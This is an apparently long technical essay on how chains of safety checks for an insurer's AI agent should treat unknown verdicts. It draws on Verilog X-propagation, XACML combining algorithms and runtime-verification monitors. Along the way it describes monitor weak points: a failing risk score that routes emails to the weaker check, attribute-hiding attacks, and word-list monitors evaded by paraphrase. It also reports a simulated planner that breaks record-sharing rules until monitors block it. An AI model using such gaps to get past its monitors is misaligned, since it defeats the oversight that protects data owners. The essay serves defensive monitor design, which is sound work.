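Merging also loses links between results. If one branch sets two bits to 0 and 1 and the other sets them to 1 and 0, both bits become X after the merge, and the simulation no longer records that exactly one of them is 1. *Forbench* (Yang, Che and colleagues, 2026) keeps such links by storing a formula equivalent to "0 if `sel`, otherwise 1" and passing it to a solver when an answer is needed. Following every path separately would also keep them, but the number of paths can double at every branch. Formulas avoid copying the whole simulation at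 each branch, although a solver may take a long time on a large formula.

The extra work is necessary only when an X is present. *PyHGL* (2023), a framework for designing hardware in Python, uses a two-valued calculation for each gate and switches to three values when an unknown reaches it. Unknowns rarely reach a gate in ordinary designs, so most of the simulation doesn't have to track X.

### Catching an X before it reaches a branch

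Engineers can also try to prove that no X ever reaches a critical point. Zhao and colleagues used a commercial tool that automatically generates such claims for clocks, resets, outputs and the conditions of `if` and `case` statements. For each claim, the tool returns a proof, a counterexample or a *bounded proof*, which covers only a limited number of clock cycles. The tool quickly found the bug when they ran it on the part of the audio module they knew was faulty. When they ran it on the whole module with a two-hour limit, it reported no violations and returned only bounded proofs. The bug was still there, so it would have been a mistake to count the bounded proofs as passes. A simpler analysis looked for the source of the X instead of following its effects. It tested only whether the design could read past the end of a list, and it found the fault in the whole module very quickly.

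The proof also depends on what engineers assume about parts they can't analyse, such as memories. Zhao and colleagues assumed by default that these never output X, and added exceptions by hand. A firm that analysed its own chain would face the same problem with a classifier on somebody else's server. The firm could prove that no unknown reaches a branch by assuming that the server always responds, but the proof wouldn't hold during an outage.

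Sutherland prefers an assertion, a statement that reports an error when a condition doesn't hold, directly in front of each important `if`:

```
assert (!$isunknown(sel)) else $error("sel is unknown");
```

These assertions report an X where it arises, so an engineer doesn't have to trace it back through thousands of gates. Engineers can switch them off during a reset, when they expect Xs. Sutherland's two examples are printed with the polarity reversed, so they report an error when the condition is known and accept it when it is X. A user would notice that mistake quickly because almost every ordinary value would trigger an error, but a broken assertion that never reported anything would be much harder to notice.

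Reporting every unknown can produce too many messages. Piper and Vimjam monitored a controller for a data bus over 344,108 clock cycles. An unknown could have affected its data output 38,490 times, usually without consequences. The command register, which they suspected of causing a hidden error, was affected only twice. They therefore counted the occurrences for each signal and printed a message only for the first. For a safety chain, this suggests counting all unknowns but raising an alarm only for those that reach a branch or a final decision.

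### Replacing an X when the answer comes out unknown

In *ternary verification*, engineers use X to save work. They set every input that seems irrelevant to X and test whether the circuit meets a requirement. If the result is a pass or a fail, they don't need to consider the values of those inputs. If the result is X, they need to specify more of them.

In *Automatic Refinement and Vacuity Detection for Symbolic Trajectory Evaluation*, Tzoref and Grumberg present a program that automatically traces an unknown output back to the inputs that could have caused it, replaces one of them with a *symbolic variable* and runs the test again. Like an unknown, a symbolic variable stands for 0 or 1, but it has a name, so the program can compute that "*v* or not *v*" is true.

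One of their tests stores a label in a memory that finds entries by label, then searches for it one step later. The search should succeed, but the answer is X at first, because the memory might write something else during the search at an unknown address, which makes its entire contents unknown. The program replaces the signal that permits writing with a variable, but the answer is still X. It then also replaces the address with a variable in the cases where a write takes place. Now the test passes, because anything the memory writes at that moment is the same label again.

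Replacing too many inputs with variables can exhaust the computer's memory, while replacing too few leads to repeated inconclusive runs. On two circuits with 83 and 157 inputs, Tzoref and Grumberg's program settled all seven test requirements after one to eleven rounds of replacement.

Another method is to split an unknown input into the separate cases 0 and 1. Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate it with an aircraft landing-gear controller, based on a bug they had found. The crew must always be able to extend the gear again. With every input at X, the check of this requirement returns unknown. Splitting only the first input after a restart is enough to show that the controller can reach a state in which the gear stays retracted permanently. Onderka and Ratschan also prove that adding detail can't make their method lose a result it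 has already proved, as could happen with some earlier methods. A chain of checks needs this property too, which is called monotonicity.

Symbolic variables are also useful for monitors that miss a reading. In an example from *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022), the sum of the last three readings must not exceed 15. The first reading, *r*, is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. After three readings the sum is *r* + 9, which is at most 14, so the rule holds. After the fourth, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the oldest reading:

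```
(r + 9) + 7 - r = 16
```

The missing reading *r* cancels out, and the monitor reports a violation. If a plain X replaced *r*, the running total would stay unknown forever, because X minus X is X.

### What a missing score does to router C

The code of router C has the same form as the Verilog example:

```
if risk > 0.8:
    verdict = deep_check(email)
else:
    verdict = quick_check(email)
```

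Suppose the risk model fails on the email with the claim file and returns NaN. The comparison is false, so the email goes to the quick check. That check searches for things like card numbers, finds none and correctly returns a pass. The deep check would have compared the recipient with the permissions on the file. A and B also pass the email, and D passes it once the agent has recorded its access. The final log shows four genuine passes.

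Adding up the verdicts doesn't reveal the problem either, because C applied to one email and returned one verdict, so the totals are right. The firm would have to log the risk score and which branch ran, or test for a missing score before the `if`. Otherwise, anyone who can make the risk model fail can choose the weaker check, as the Trojan's designer used X to avoid the branch that would have exposed the Trojan.

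Merging would mean running both checks whenever the score is missing. If both pass or both fail the email, C returns that verdict. If they disagree, or either gives no verdict, C returns unknown.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 emails a week have no risk score. The deep check would fail 6 of those 200, and the quick check would fail one of the same 6.

| Treatment of the 200 emails | Pass | Fail | Unknown | Deep checks |
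|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only, as in the code above | 199 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both checks, merged | 194 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Always unknown, as in X-merge | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Deep check only | 194 | 6 | 0 | 200 |

The merge leaves only five emails unresolved, the ones for which the risk score would have decided the outcome.

Suppose a deep check takes 20 seconds of computing time and a quick one 0.1 seconds, and that 980 of the emails with a score are high-risk. With the original code, C's checks take about 5.7 hours a week. Merging adds 200 deep checks, which take 1.1 hours, an increase of about 20%. But if the risk model is down for the whole week, every email needs both checks, which takes about 56 hours. The deep check might then time out on some emails, and the missing verdicts would give C new unknowns. A firm that merges therefore needs a limit on how many deep checks it starts,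 and a rule for the emails above that limit.

For this router, running the deep check alone is better than merging. The two branches of a circuit are equal alternatives, and only the condition determines which is right. C's deep check, however, is more thorough than the quick one, which the firm uses to save time. Once the deep check has failed an email, it makes little sense to call the result unknown because a low risk score might have prevented that check from running. The deep check alone takes almost as long as the merge and settles all 200 cases. Merging suits a router that chooses between sets of rules when neither set is stricter in every respect, such as the rules of two countries when the recipient's country is unknown.

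The firm can also save work, as ternary verification does, by leaving the score unknown until the result depends on it. If B finds the recipient on the blocklist, the firm doesn't need the score. If the other checks pass the email, the firm can rerun the risk model and run the deep check only if the model fails again.

### Where the analogy fails

An X in a simulation nearly always means that the wire will carry 0 or 1 but the simulation doesn't determine which. But a safety check can return unknown because nobody has decided the question. Suppose the firm's policy allows it to share claim files with garages for repairs but doesn't mention medical notes, and this file contains some. The deep check then has no answer to find in the policy.

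Unless B stops the email anyway, the firm needs a decision from the person responsible for the policy. A retry can't supply that decision, and neither can a stronger model, which might return a confident pass but would be making a new rule to do so.

Circuit designers can assign X to a signal to leave its value open. The software that turns Verilog into gates then treats the X as "don't care" and picks whichever value gives the smaller circuit. A gap in a safety policy isn't permission to pick the easier answer, and the practice is risky even in hardware. Turpin describes a small design that passed a simulated test although two of the four circuits the software could have built would have failed it. Turpin advises engineers to treat a "don't care" as a "don't know" until they have proved that the case can't occur.

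Verilog uses the same symbol, X, for both meanings and for several others. Lööw (2025) writes in *The Simulation Semantics of Synthesisable Verilog* that the role of X is hard to state briefly because it can mean an unknown value, an invalid value or an error, and cites a count of eight situations in which it arises. SQL's `NULL` is similarly ambiguous, so a chain of checks that copied either symbol would need to store the reason with each unknown.

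The consequences of an error also differ. A simulator only predicts what a circuit will do, so engineers can still find a mistake before customers use the chip. A wrong branch in a safety chain takes effect immediately, and the claim file is gone. Broadcom's engineers learned about the audio bug because the system hung. An email that reaches the wrong garage causes no such failure, so the firm may never find out that it should have run the deep check.

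## Access-control rules: recording which outcomes an unknown could still have

SQL and Verilog each use a single symbol for every unknown, regardless of how the missing answer could affect the outcome. But if the blocklist is unreadable, the missing answer could only give the firm a reason to stop the email, whereas if the register of garages under contract is down, it could only give the firm a reason to send it. Access control, the field concerned with who may do what with which data, has a notation that records this difference.

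The notation is part of XACML, a standard language for access rules. The approved version is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from OASIS, a non-profit body that publishes software standards. In XACML, a *decision point* evaluates the rules, and a separate *enforcement point*, here the firm's mail tool, requests a decision and then carries out the action or refuses it.

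The decision point returns Permit, Deny, Indeterminate or NotApplicable. The first three correspond to pass, fail and unknown. NotApplicable is broader than the "not applicable" of a safety check, because of the way XACML rules work. Each rule has a condition and an effect, which is either Permit or Deny. If the condition is true, the rule returns its effect, and if it is false, the rule returns NotApplicable. Suppose the firm writes three rules:

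```
P1: permit if the recipient is a garage under contract
P2: permit if the customer has agreed to the sharing in writing
B:  deny if the recipient's address is on the blocklist
```

B returns NotApplicable both for an email to a colleague, whom the blocklist doesn't cover, and for an email to an outsider whom B has looked up and cleared.

### What an Indeterminate could still have been

If the contract register is down, P1 can't evaluate its condition. With the register working, P1 would have returned Permit or NotApplicable, but not Deny, so in version 3.0 its result is Indeterminate{P}. If B can't read the blocklist, it returns Indeterminate{D}, because it could have returned Deny but not Permit. A *policy*, or group of rules, can contain both kinds, so it can also return Indeterminate{DP}. The letters don't record whether NotApplicable is possible.

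A policy can have a *target*, a condition that must hold for the policy to apply. Suppose the firm's three rules apply only to claim files, and the type of the attached file is unknown. If the rules return Permit, the policy returns Indeterminate{P}, because the permission counts only if the file is a claim file. If the rules return NotApplicable, so does the policy, because the file type makes no difference.

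### Deny-overrides, case by case

A *combining algorithm* turns the results of several rules into one. The algorithm for cases in which an objection should beat a permission is *deny-overrides*. It uses the first of these lines that matches:

```
any Deny                                        -> Deny
any Indeterminate{DP}                           -> Indeterminate{DP}
Indeterminate{D} with Permit/Indeterminate{P}   -> Indeterminate{DP}
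any Indeterminate{D}                            -> Indeterminate{D}
any Permit                                      -> Permit
any Indeterminate{P}                            -> Indeterminate{P}
otherwise                                       -> NotApplicable
```

Suppose the customer has agreed in writing, so P2 returns Permit, and B has cleared the address. The contract register is down, so P1 returns Indeterminate{P}. With a working register, P1 would have returned either Permit or NotApplicable. The combined result would be Permit in both cases because of P2, so deny-overrides returns Permit.

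Now suppose the register works but the blocklist is unreadable. P2 still returns Permit, and B returns Indeterminate{D}. The right answer is Deny if the address is on the list and Permit otherwise, so deny-overrides returns Indeterminate{DP}.

A Deny settles the result whatever the other rules return, as a fail does in a chain where every check must pass.

In Kleene's logic, the formula for whether the firm may send the email is `(P1 OR P2) AND NOT B`, which gives the same answers in these three cases. The letters let the algorithm work out those answers from a list of results, without knowing the formula.

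OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML 3.0 that also works with newer data formats, still uses this notation, with the same seven steps.

### What a single Indeterminate loses

Some products document a simpler algorithm. *Combining algorithms*, a manual page from the authorisation software company Axiomatics, gives deny-overrides a fixed order of precedence: Deny, Indeterminate, Permit, NotApplicable. P2's Permit and P1's Indeterminate therefore combine to Indeterminate. When the register is down, a mail tool that fails closed would then stop an email that the customer has agreed to, even though the register couldn't have changed the answer.

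The simpler version also makes the result depend on how the firm groups its rules. Rich Levinson, a member of the XACML committee, gave an example in a 2008 mailing-list exchange titled *Combining algorithms*. At the time, the algorithm for combining rules took account of each rule's effect, but the one for combining policies did not. In a version of his example with the firm's rules, P2 returns Permit, P1 is Indeterminate and B is NotApplicable. If all three rules are in one policy, the result is Permit. If the firm moves P1 and B to a separate policy, that policy returns Indeterminate, and so does its combination with P2. The email then stops even though no rule has changed. With the letters, the separate policy returns Indeterminate{P} and the combined result is Permit again.

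XACML 2.0 and an early draft of 3.0 could return Deny even when no policy contained a rule that could deny anything. In *D-Algebra for Composing Access Control Policy Decisions*, Ni, Bertino and Lobo (2009) showed this with two policies that had one permission rule each. One rule returned Permit and the other was Indeterminate, and XACML combined them to Deny. Ni, Bertino and Lobo proposed treating every result as the set of decisions still possible, so that an undecided permission rule returns the set of Permit and NotApplicable.

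XACML 3.0 partly records which outcomes an Indeterminate result could still have. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) calls its method rather ad hoc. The paper also criticizes XACML for using Indeterminate for two unrelated things, an error and the ordinary result of the only-one-applicable algorithm when more than one policy applied. The 2026 draft drops that algorithm.

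The mail tool never receives the letters in the extended values. OASIS's 2024 draft of version 4.0 requires the decision point to reduce any extended value to a plain Indeterminate in its final answer. The decision point can add a status code that distinguishes a missing fact from a processing error, and it can list the facts it needs. The enforcement point may then ask again and supply them. The decision point must not list a fact that the request already contained, so the exchange can't go on forever. Neither the status code nor the list shows whether the missing fact could have led to a Permit.

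### Algorithms that always decide

Two XACML algorithms, *deny-unless-permit* and *permit-unless-deny*, never return Indeterminate or NotApplicable. *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any result is Permit, and Deny otherwise. *Permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any result is Deny, and Permit otherwise. A third algorithm, *first-applicable*, takes the results in order and returns the first that isn't NotApplicable. The table compares them, with results listed in the order the rules appear.

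| Results | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, Deny | Deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |
| Permit, Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Indeterminate{D}, Permit | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Indeterminate{P}, Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Indeterminate{D} only | Indeterminate{D} | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate |
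| NotApplicable only | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit | NotApplicable |

Under deny-unless-permit, a single Permit outweighs any number of Denies, despite the cautious-sounding name. If the firm applied it directly to P1, P2 and B, a customer's consent would be enough to send the file to an address on the blocklist. Permit-unless-deny enforces the blocklist when it is readable but fails open when it isn't. To give Denies priority and also fail closed, the firm has to nest two algorithms. Deny-overrides combines the rules, and deny-unless-permit then turns any result except Permit into Deny.

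First-applicable stops at an Indeterminate, which is sensible because the undecided rule might have determined the result before any later rule was checked. But stopping can be needlessly cautious, as in the fourth row, where the email would get a Permit from one rule or the other however the unknown turned out.

Axiomatics also offers an algorithm called onPermitApplySecond, which works like an `if`/`else` statement. If the first policy returns Permit, the second decides. If the first returns Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, an optional third policy decides. An unknown therefore takes the `else` branch, as a missing risk score does in router C. If the third policy then returns Permit, the final result doesn't show that the first policy was Indeterminate.

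### The 2008 dispute over where to convert

The mail tool has to respond in some way to an Indeterminate. In late 2008, while preparing version 3.0, the XACML committee argued about which part of the system should choose the response.

One option was to convert Indeterminate in every combining step. Version 2.0 did this when it combined policies with deny-overrides, turning any Indeterminate into a Deny. Levinson quoted a committee member who saw this sort of handling as the whole point of Indeterminate. The member wanted combining algorithms to deal with errors wherever they could, so that the errors wouldn't reach the client. Erik Rissanen, the draft's editor, felt strongly that the basic algorithms should not be biased in this way, because a policy with no Deny rules could then return Deny.

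Rissanen preferred to leave the conversion to the enforcement point, thinking that most people would not want to hide errors from the component that has to act on them. XACML defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows an action only on Permit, and a permit-biased one, which refuses only on Deny. The weakness of this arrangement is that the standard also defines a third kind, the base enforcement point, but not what it does after an Indeterminate. A firm with a mail tool, a file tool and a payment tool would have to choose the right kind of enforcement point for each.

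Levinson wanted an algorithm that could "cap off" a set of policies so that the decision point always returned Permit or Deny. Levinson first thought that ordinary algorithms could do this by placing an automatic Deny beside the other policies under *permit-overrides*, the mirror image of deny-overrides. Rissanen pointed out that this would not work. Under permit-overrides, an unknown that might have been a Permit outranks a Deny, so the final result would still be Indeterminate.

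They also disagreed about the letters. Rissanen at first thought that they added complexity for little value, and trusted the four-step algorithm more than the seven-step one. Levinson replied with the regrouping example. By December Rissanen had accepted the letters and proposed four algorithms: deny-overrides and permit-overrides without bias, plus deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny for anyone who wanted a cap. Levinson agreed. Rissanen noted that the standard couldn't include every algorithm someone might want, since even a simple count gave about 4.3 billion possible combining algorithms.

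The cap changed between Levinson's description of the biased algorithm, where Deny took precedence over Permit, and deny-unless-permit in the current drafts, where Permit takes precedence. The change makes no difference at the top, because the cap receives only one result there, but it matters if someone uses the algorithm further down.

For a chain of safety checks, converting Indeterminate results at every step seems clearly the worst option, because it destroys information that later steps need and can stop an email that no check objected to. The choice between converting at the top and converting at the enforcement point is closer. A cap at the top applies the same rule to every tool, but a Deny alone doesn't show that supplying a missing fact might have changed the result. A firm can get most of the benefits of both by capping the result and sending the original Indeterminate along with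 it.

### Getting a better answer by withholding a fact

The committee rejected one pair of algorithms that would have returned Indeterminate only if no rule gave a definite answer, so a Permit would have overridden an Indeterminate{D}. Levinson had listed them for completeness but argued against them. Someone who had received a Deny could leave out the fact that caused it, turn the Deny into an Indeterminate, and gain access through another rule's Permit.

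The weakness extends beyond those two algorithms to any case where a request gets a Permit but would get a Deny if it contained one more true fact. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi had already defined a policy as *safe* if an incomplete request gets access only when the complete one would. In *PTaCL* (2011), which presents a simpler language for the same kind of rules, Crampton and Morisset named the exploit an *attribute-hiding attack*. An attribute is any fact the rules use, such as a role or an address. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (2013) gives the example of a document submitted by an Austrian member that no other Austrian member may see. Another Austrian member could read it by corrupting the record of their own nationality.

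XACML's `MustBePresent` setting determines what happens when an attribute that a rule needs is missing. If it is true, the result is Indeterminate. If it is false, the rule receives an empty collection and evaluation continues. Suppose the agent addresses its email to "garage-partners" and the customer has agreed to the sharing. With `MustBePresent` set to false, B searches an empty collection of addresses for one on the blocklist, finds none and returns NotApplicable. P2 returns Permit and the email goes out. Deny-overrides has worked correctly, but B never returned an Indeterminate with a letter recording the outcome it could still have had.

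In version 3.0, rule authors must always choose a value for `MustBePresent`. The 2026 draft makes the setting optional and false by default, to simplify the rules in most cases. This is convenient for a permission rule, because a missing fact then only stops the rule from granting access. But if the author of a Deny rule forgets the setting, the rule fails open when a fact is missing.

Setting it to true doesn't remove the problem, because a field can be filled in but incomplete. For example, a system might admit Belgians but refuse anyone with Dutch nationality, even if they are also Belgian. If someone with both passports shows only the Belgian one, the nationality field isn't empty, so every rule returns a definite result and the system lets them in.

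David Chadwick, another participant in the 2008 discussion, thought the decision point couldn't solve this. It can never distinguish a person who has no criminal record from one who has concealed one, so in his view it should treat them identically, and the problem belongs to the component that collects the facts. Chadwick is right that the decision point can't distinguish these two people, but it can still report that its answer depends on an unconfirmed fact.

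### Evaluating every possible completion

Crampton, Morisset and Zannone proposed such a report in *On missing attributes in access control* (2015). Their *extended evaluation* is the exhaustive method from Kleene's logic, applied to the facts in a request instead of the verdicts:

1. Start with the facts in the request.
2. Form every larger request that adds facts which could be missing.
3. Evaluate each of these requests as if it were complete.
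4. Return the set of all the decisions obtained.

For the person with the Belgian passport, the set contains Permit and Deny, because adding a Dutch nationality would change the answer. The method also avoids some false unknowns. If the firm wrote its policy on encryption and labels as two permission rules, deny-overrides would return Indeterminate{P} for the encrypted, labelled email to "garage-partners". Extended evaluation tries both kinds of recipient and returns Permit.

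Recording every outcome that is still possible makes the system less useful. Any Belgian might have a hidden Dutch passport, so the set of possible outcomes is the same for all Belgians, and a system that failed closed would admit none of them. The method therefore also needs negative facts, such as confirmation that a person is not Dutch.

The other drawback is the amount of computation. With 206 countries, a request that lists one nationality has 2^205 possible completions, a number with 62 digits. Most of these are absurd, and constraints can exclude them. If nobody can hold more than three nationalities, 21,116 completions remain. Constraints also improve the answers. Under that limit, someone who has shown Belgian, British and French passports can't have a fourth nationality, so the only possible decision is Permit.

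*Efficient extended ABAC evaluation* (Morisset, 2018) describes a way to reduce the computation needed to answer each request. Before any request arrives, a program converts the policy and its constraints into *binary decision diagrams*, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that share their common parts. There is one diagram for each possible decision. The program then answers a request by following a single path through each diagram, and no path can have more questions than there are possible facts.

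The group later measured this on three real policies. The largest, for a system that manages academic conferences, had 298 rules, and its diagrams took about 1.5 seconds to build. Diagrams for the other two, from an online shop and a web service for authorisation, took less than four seconds to build even when each numerical attribute could have 50 values. Answering requests was also clearly faster than with a solver. The results are good for policies of this size, but a diagram can grow exponentially in the worst case, and the method requires a finite list of values for every attribute.

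The quality of the answers depended heavily on the constraints. Without them, every possible request to the conference system could have turned into a Permit, so the analysis gave its users no information. With them, 59% of possible requests could have. Somebody has to write the constraints, of which the authorisation service needed 41, and keep them correct, since a wrong one can hide an attack.

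The diagrams can also show which facts are worth protecting. The group counted how often adding a given fact to a request changed the decision. In the authorisation service, users could gain nothing by hiding facts as long as the system controlled one attribute, the type of object requested. Similarly, the insurance firm might look up the members of a distribution list itself instead of relying on the agent to supply them.

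Guessing is an alternative that takes less work. *Handling Incomplete Information in Policy Evaluation using Attribute Similarity* uses the relationships between attributes to evaluate a policy probabilistically when some are missing. This may work well if facts go missing by accident. It is riskier if the requester chooses which facts to leave out, because the known facts are then the ones the requester wanted the system to see.

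### The insurance firm's checks under deny-overrides

The firm can now put its safety checks into the same policy as P1, the rule that permits emails to garages under contract. A, B and C become Deny rules. Each rule returns NotApplicable if its check passes the email, Deny if the check fails it, and Indeterminate{D} if the check's verdict is unknown. P2 doesn't apply here because the customer hasn't agreed to anything in writing.

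| P1: garage under contract? | A | B | C | Deny-overrides | Outcomes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | pass | pass | pass | Permit | Permit |
| yes | unknown | pass | pass | Indeterminate{DP} | Permit or Deny |
| yes | unknown | fail | pass | Deny | Deny |
| unknown | pass | pass | pass | Indeterminate{P} | Permit or NotApplicable |
| no | unknown | pass | pass | Indeterminate{D} | Deny or NotApplicable |
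| unknown | unknown | pass | pass | Indeterminate{DP} | all three |

If the mail tool sends an email only on Permit, the firm can block the email in the fifth row without waiting for the server, because no answer from A can produce a Permit. In the fourth row, checking the paper contract would be enough to send it. The mail tool can use this information only if it receives the letters, so a firm that builds its own chain shouldn't remove them at the end, as XACML does.

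A check that must be able to stop an email has to be a Deny rule, however its question is phrased. C checks whether a message is safe to send, so a programmer might naturally write it as a Permit rule. Under deny-overrides, however, Permit rules are alternatives, and any one of them is enough. If C is a Permit rule and times out, its result is Indeterminate{P}, which P1's Permit overrides, and the email goes out without a verdict from C. Even a clear "no" from C would only produce NotApplicable.

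D doesn't fit the table. It checks whether the agent has recorded its access to the file, and the verdict is normally still unknown when the agent calls the mail tool. As a Deny rule, D would return Indeterminate{D} every time and turn each Permit into Indeterminate{DP}. XACML can handle such a requirement better by attaching an *obligation*, or duty, to a Permit. The enforcement point may then allow the action only if it understands the duty and can and will carry it out. The firm could attach "record the access" to P1's Permit, and the mail tool would write the record before sending the email. If the rule instead required something only the agent could do later in the session, the mail tool couldn't guarantee it, and D would still have to wait to see whether the agent did it.

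## Monitors of AI agents that return more than three verdicts

Monitor D must wait because its rule concerns something the agent may still do, while B lacks information about the present when it can't read the blocklist. Researchers in *runtime verification*, the field that builds monitors like D, split the unknown verdict into finer values in the 2000s. Some recent monitors for AI agents use the same values but with a different meaning.

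### Judging a log that is still growing

In runtime verification, an engineer writes a rule in a formal language, and a program translates it into a monitor that reads the events of one run. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, contrasts this with model checking, which examines every possible run and therefore needs a model of the whole system. A monitor needs only the events, so it works on systems whose inner workings are unknown.

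The rules are often in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic and normally applies to infinite sequences of events, whereas a log is finite. Bauer and colleagues therefore defined *LTL3*, which gives a rule one of three values for the log so far:

```
true:          every possible continuation satisfies the rule
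false:         no possible continuation satisfies it
inconclusive:  some continuations satisfy it and others don't
```

This applies the method of trying every replacement to future events instead of missing verdicts. A monitor can't always work out the verdict on a rule from the verdicts on its parts, as with a formula that contains the same unknown twice. For example, before the first event, "the first event is an email" and "the first event is not an email" are both inconclusive, but the rule that joins them with "or" is true.

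*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by the same three researchers, names two requirements that LTL3 meets. *Impartiality* means that a monitor never returns true or false while the outcome is still open. *Anticipation* means that it returns one of them as soon as every possible continuation of the log would give that verdict. A logic with only two values cannot be impartial, because it has to return true or false even when the outcome is still open.

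How soon a monitor can decide depends on how the firm words the rule. The paper on LTL3 includes the example that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. The firm could require the agent to record its access to a file before it sends any email. If the agent calls the mail tool first, the rule is false, and if it records the access first, the rule is true whatever happens later. The mail tool would then always get a definite answer, but the agent would have to record its access earlier than D's present rule requires.

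Other rules, such as "every request is eventually acknowledged", are inconclusive for every finite log, because a new request may always arrive and an acknowledgement may always follow. Such rules are common in practice, so Bauer and colleagues introduced a four-valued logic, *RV-LTL*. If LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL judges the rule as if the log ended at that point. The result is *presumably false* if an obligation is outstanding and *presumably true* if none is.

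D's rule settles when the session ends. In this example, the agent sends the email first and records its access afterwards:

| Event | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | inconclusive | presumably true |
| The agent opens the claim file | inconclusive | presumably false |
| The agent calls the mail tool | inconclusive | presumably false |
| The agent records its access | inconclusive | presumably true |
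| The session ends | true | true |

If the session had ended straight after the email, the last value would have been false in both columns.

The mail tool gets "presumably false" although the agent has done nothing wrong. The value would be the same even if agents recorded their access in 99% of sessions, so it isn't an estimate of what the agent will do, and the mail tool shouldn't treat it as a fail. The value is more useful at the end of a session, when the firm's software could remind the agent of a missing record before closing the log.

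D also needs a separate copy of the rule for each file. If a log entry shows only that the agent "recorded an access", and not for which file, that one entry satisfies the rule for two open files.

Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider object that RV-LTL can return "presumably true" at every step of a run that breaks the rule. Suppose the rule is that an agent must eventually settle on one of two servers and use only that one. An agent that alternates between them forever breaks this rule. But at every step, the log ends with the use of one server, so if the run stopped there, the agent would seem to have settled. D's rule avoids this problem because any wrong presumption is corrected when the session ends.

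### Presumed violations and the blocking set

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses the four values of RV-LTL to mark guesses about the present instead of the future. Its main example is a simulated agent that plans medical evacuation flights for military staff and manages the casualties' records.

Three monitors read the same stream of the agent's actions. One checks where aircraft and records are and where they could go, another checks the order and timing of actions, and the third checks the content of free text. The text monitor returns a definite verdict if a record carries an explicit classification marking. Otherwise it searches the text for words from a fixed list, and a match produces only a presumptive verdict that the record contains casualty identifiers.

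All the rules concern the past or the present, so later events never change a verdict. "Presumably" means only that the verdict rests on a heuristic. D's rule doesn't fit this scheme. Kekatos and colleagues say the system would need one value for truth and another for confidence to include rules about the future.

The worst verdict wins, in this order:

```
violated > presumably violated > presumably satisfied > satisfied
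```

This is Kleene's AND with the unknown value split in two. A definite violation decides the result, as a Deny does under deny-overrides in access control, but a heuristic alone can't produce a definite violation. The system also stores the *provenance* of each decision (which monitors determined the verdict and which conditions made the rule apply), so an operator can see whether a refusal is based on a calculation or on a word from the list.

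A two-valued program cannot distinguish presumed violations from definite ones. When the team ran MonPoly, an established monitoring program, on their timing rules, it reported one of the presumed violations as definite.

The system tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the verdict allows it. A *blocking set* lists the verdicts that lead to a refusal:

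```
default:        {violated}
precautionary:  {violated, presumably violated}
```

Under the default setting, a presumed violation goes to an operator, which takes the operator's time. Under the precautionary setting, the system refuses the action instead. Neither setting covers "presumably satisfied", so that verdict counts as a pass even though it is a guess.

The scheme has no verdict for a monitor that has formed no judgment. If check A in the firm's chain times out, it has no basis for either presumption, but it would still have to return one. "Presumably satisfied" would let the email through, and "presumably violated" would lead to a review or a refusal. Kekatos and colleagues suggest replacing the word list with a classifier that can abstain. Its abstentions would also become one of the two presumptions, and someone would have to decide which.

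They tested the system on nine runs that attempted a violation and nine harmless ones:

| Monitors and setting | Violations that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Any one of the three monitors | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Best pair of monitors | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, default setting | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

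The two settings gave different results in only one run, where the text monitor treated an unmarked record as sensitive. The default setting sent the action to an operator, and the study counted that as a successful violation, although the operator might have refused it. A second set of 18 runs, about military supplies, gave identical results, but the team had built it to mirror the first.

The precautionary setting refused no harmless run, but with only nine such runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 30%. The team also generated 400 random variations for each of the two domains. On these, the system with all three monitors missed no violation and refused no harmless run, which puts the upper limits on both error rates at about 2%. The variations came from seven families of runs that the team had designed, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of violation.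 Kekatos and colleagues also acknowledge that a word list is easy to evade by paraphrasing.

In a larger simulation, a simple planner that didn't know the rules on sharing records handled 400 missions. Adding the monitors cut the share of missions in which it broke the rules from 77% to zero, but also cut the share of records it delivered from 100% to 85%. The system refused at least one action in 308 missions, and in 248 of those the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record. Provenance helped because the planner could use it to decide whether to try another hospital or obtain a missing authority. The two settings gave the same results because none of these records led to a presumed verdict, so the evidence on presumed violations still comes from the one run and its counterpart in the second set.

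### Two definitions that turn an unknown into a verdict

In the system of Kekatos and colleagues, a condition about an undefined object is false. They reason that a record that doesn't exist yet can't be outside the area where it belongs. Libkin and Peterfreund's proposal for SQL treats comparisons the same way. Here too, the effect depends on how the rule uses the condition. For an email to "garage-partners", the condition "the recipient is on the blocklist" would be false, so the email would go out. "The recipient is a garage under contract" would also be false, so a rule that requires a contract would stop the email.

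A record without a known location would satisfy the study's rule forbidding copies outside the permitted areas but violate its rule requiring at least one copy in a medical store.

The team found a false refusal of this kind. When the agent opened a channel for sharing records, the software looked up the necessary authority under the wrong name, found nothing and treated the authority as missing. It therefore refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent had obtained that authority. The hand-written runs didn't reveal the fault because none of them combined such a channel with a valid authority.

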